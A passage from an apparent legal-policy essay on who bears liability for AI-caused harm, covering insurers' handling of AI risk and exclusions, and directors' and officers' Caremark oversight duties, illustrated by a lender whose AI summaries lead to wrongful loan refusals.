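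In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Kyle Logue also proposes varying the rule by subject. Some AI would fall under a no-fault compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation, which Logue argues would deter harm better than negligence liability under certain conditions. Financial and legal AI would stay under existing tort and fiduciary principles, with a higher standard of care.

### What insurance does to the incentive

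The calculations so far assume that the lender pays its own damages. If an insurer pays them and charges the same premium whatever the lender does, an audit saves the lender nothing. A discount for audited companies would restore the incentive, and the insurer may be better than a jury at recognising a worthless audit.

Insurers can do this only if they know what they are covering. According to a report Douglas cites, more than 90% of their exposure to AI risks is "silent", meaning policies neither include nor exclude it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the frequency and predictability of losses among the factors that affect how well insurers reduce risk. Quiet influence produces few claims, so insurers have little information for setting a discount.

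Some insurers want to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover physical injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so a claim about refused loans would normally fall under another policy. Lior doubts that exclusions will become as common for AI as they were in the early years of cyber insurance, because companies use AI for so many purposes.

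An insurance exclusion can give a wealthy deployer more reason to take care, because the deployer has to pay any damages itself. A small lender that would go bankrupt if it had to pay has less to lose, and its victims may recover nothing.

Losing insurance could also make it harder for companies to prove that their oversight is real. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that people's ability to oversee AI can't be seen in the output and declines when the system works well, because they get little practice at catching mistakes. In Bauer's model, a company can demonstrate that ability only by promising to pay if things go wrong, and courts decide how large a promise to enforce. If insurers withdraw for long enough, courts may stop enforcing large promises and not resume when insurance returns. This is a theoretical possibility, not a forecast. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026)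 considers a more hopeful arrangement in which insurers monitor whether a company's people have kept their skills.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could reduce risk and still hurt the people it is meant to protect, by raising their insurance costs more than the added safety is worth to them. If the lender had to pay the full $3 million and passed the cost on to the 44,000 applicants it approves, each would pay about $68. Those borrowers would be worse off, although the applicants it wrongly refuses would recover $3,000 each.

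### The board's duty to monitor

The person who decides whether to order an audit may have different interests from the company. Admati and colleagues find that managers' pay contracts often undermine attempts to deter misconduct. If a manager's bonus depends on this year's costs, a $400,000 audit counts against it immediately, while any damages may come due after that manager has left.

American company law makes directors personally responsible for oversight. The leading case is *Caremark*, decided in 1996 in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the version of its test that Delaware's Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. They must have acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

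In the two best-known cases, the outcome depended largely on whether the directors had set up an oversight system. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions, but the claim against its directors failed because they had established a reasonable reporting system. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

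Under *Caremark*, a lender's board with no means of hearing about faulty credit decisions could be liable, because fair lending is as central to a lender as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But a board that receives a quarterly report describing the summaries as accurate is probably safe, even if nobody has tested them for omissions. *Caremark* therefore gives directors much more reason to ask for reports than to check whether those reports are reliable.

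The duty also adds little when the company's own liability is small. Shareholders usually bring *Caremark* claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. If the lender has paid only $150,000 to applicants, its shareholders have little to recover from the directors, however much the applicants lost. A claim becomes a serious threat to directors when another rule has already made the harm expensive for the company.

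Since a 2023 decision about McDonald's, officers of Delaware companies have had a similar duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. This matters for AI because the warning signs often appear below board level. A head of lending who deliberately kept the refusal figures from the directors could be personally liable to the company. As with directors, liability for breaching this duty requires bad faith.

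In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) worry that the Act's documentation requirements will turn oversight into what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification". Courts normally avoid second-guessing directors' business decisions because they assume the directors used their own judgment. Montagnani and Passador would keep that deference only where AI informs a director's judgment and does not replace it. Under this approach, a court could ask the lender's directors what they knew about the income missing from the summaries, and a quarterly certificate of accuracy would not be a sufficient answer.
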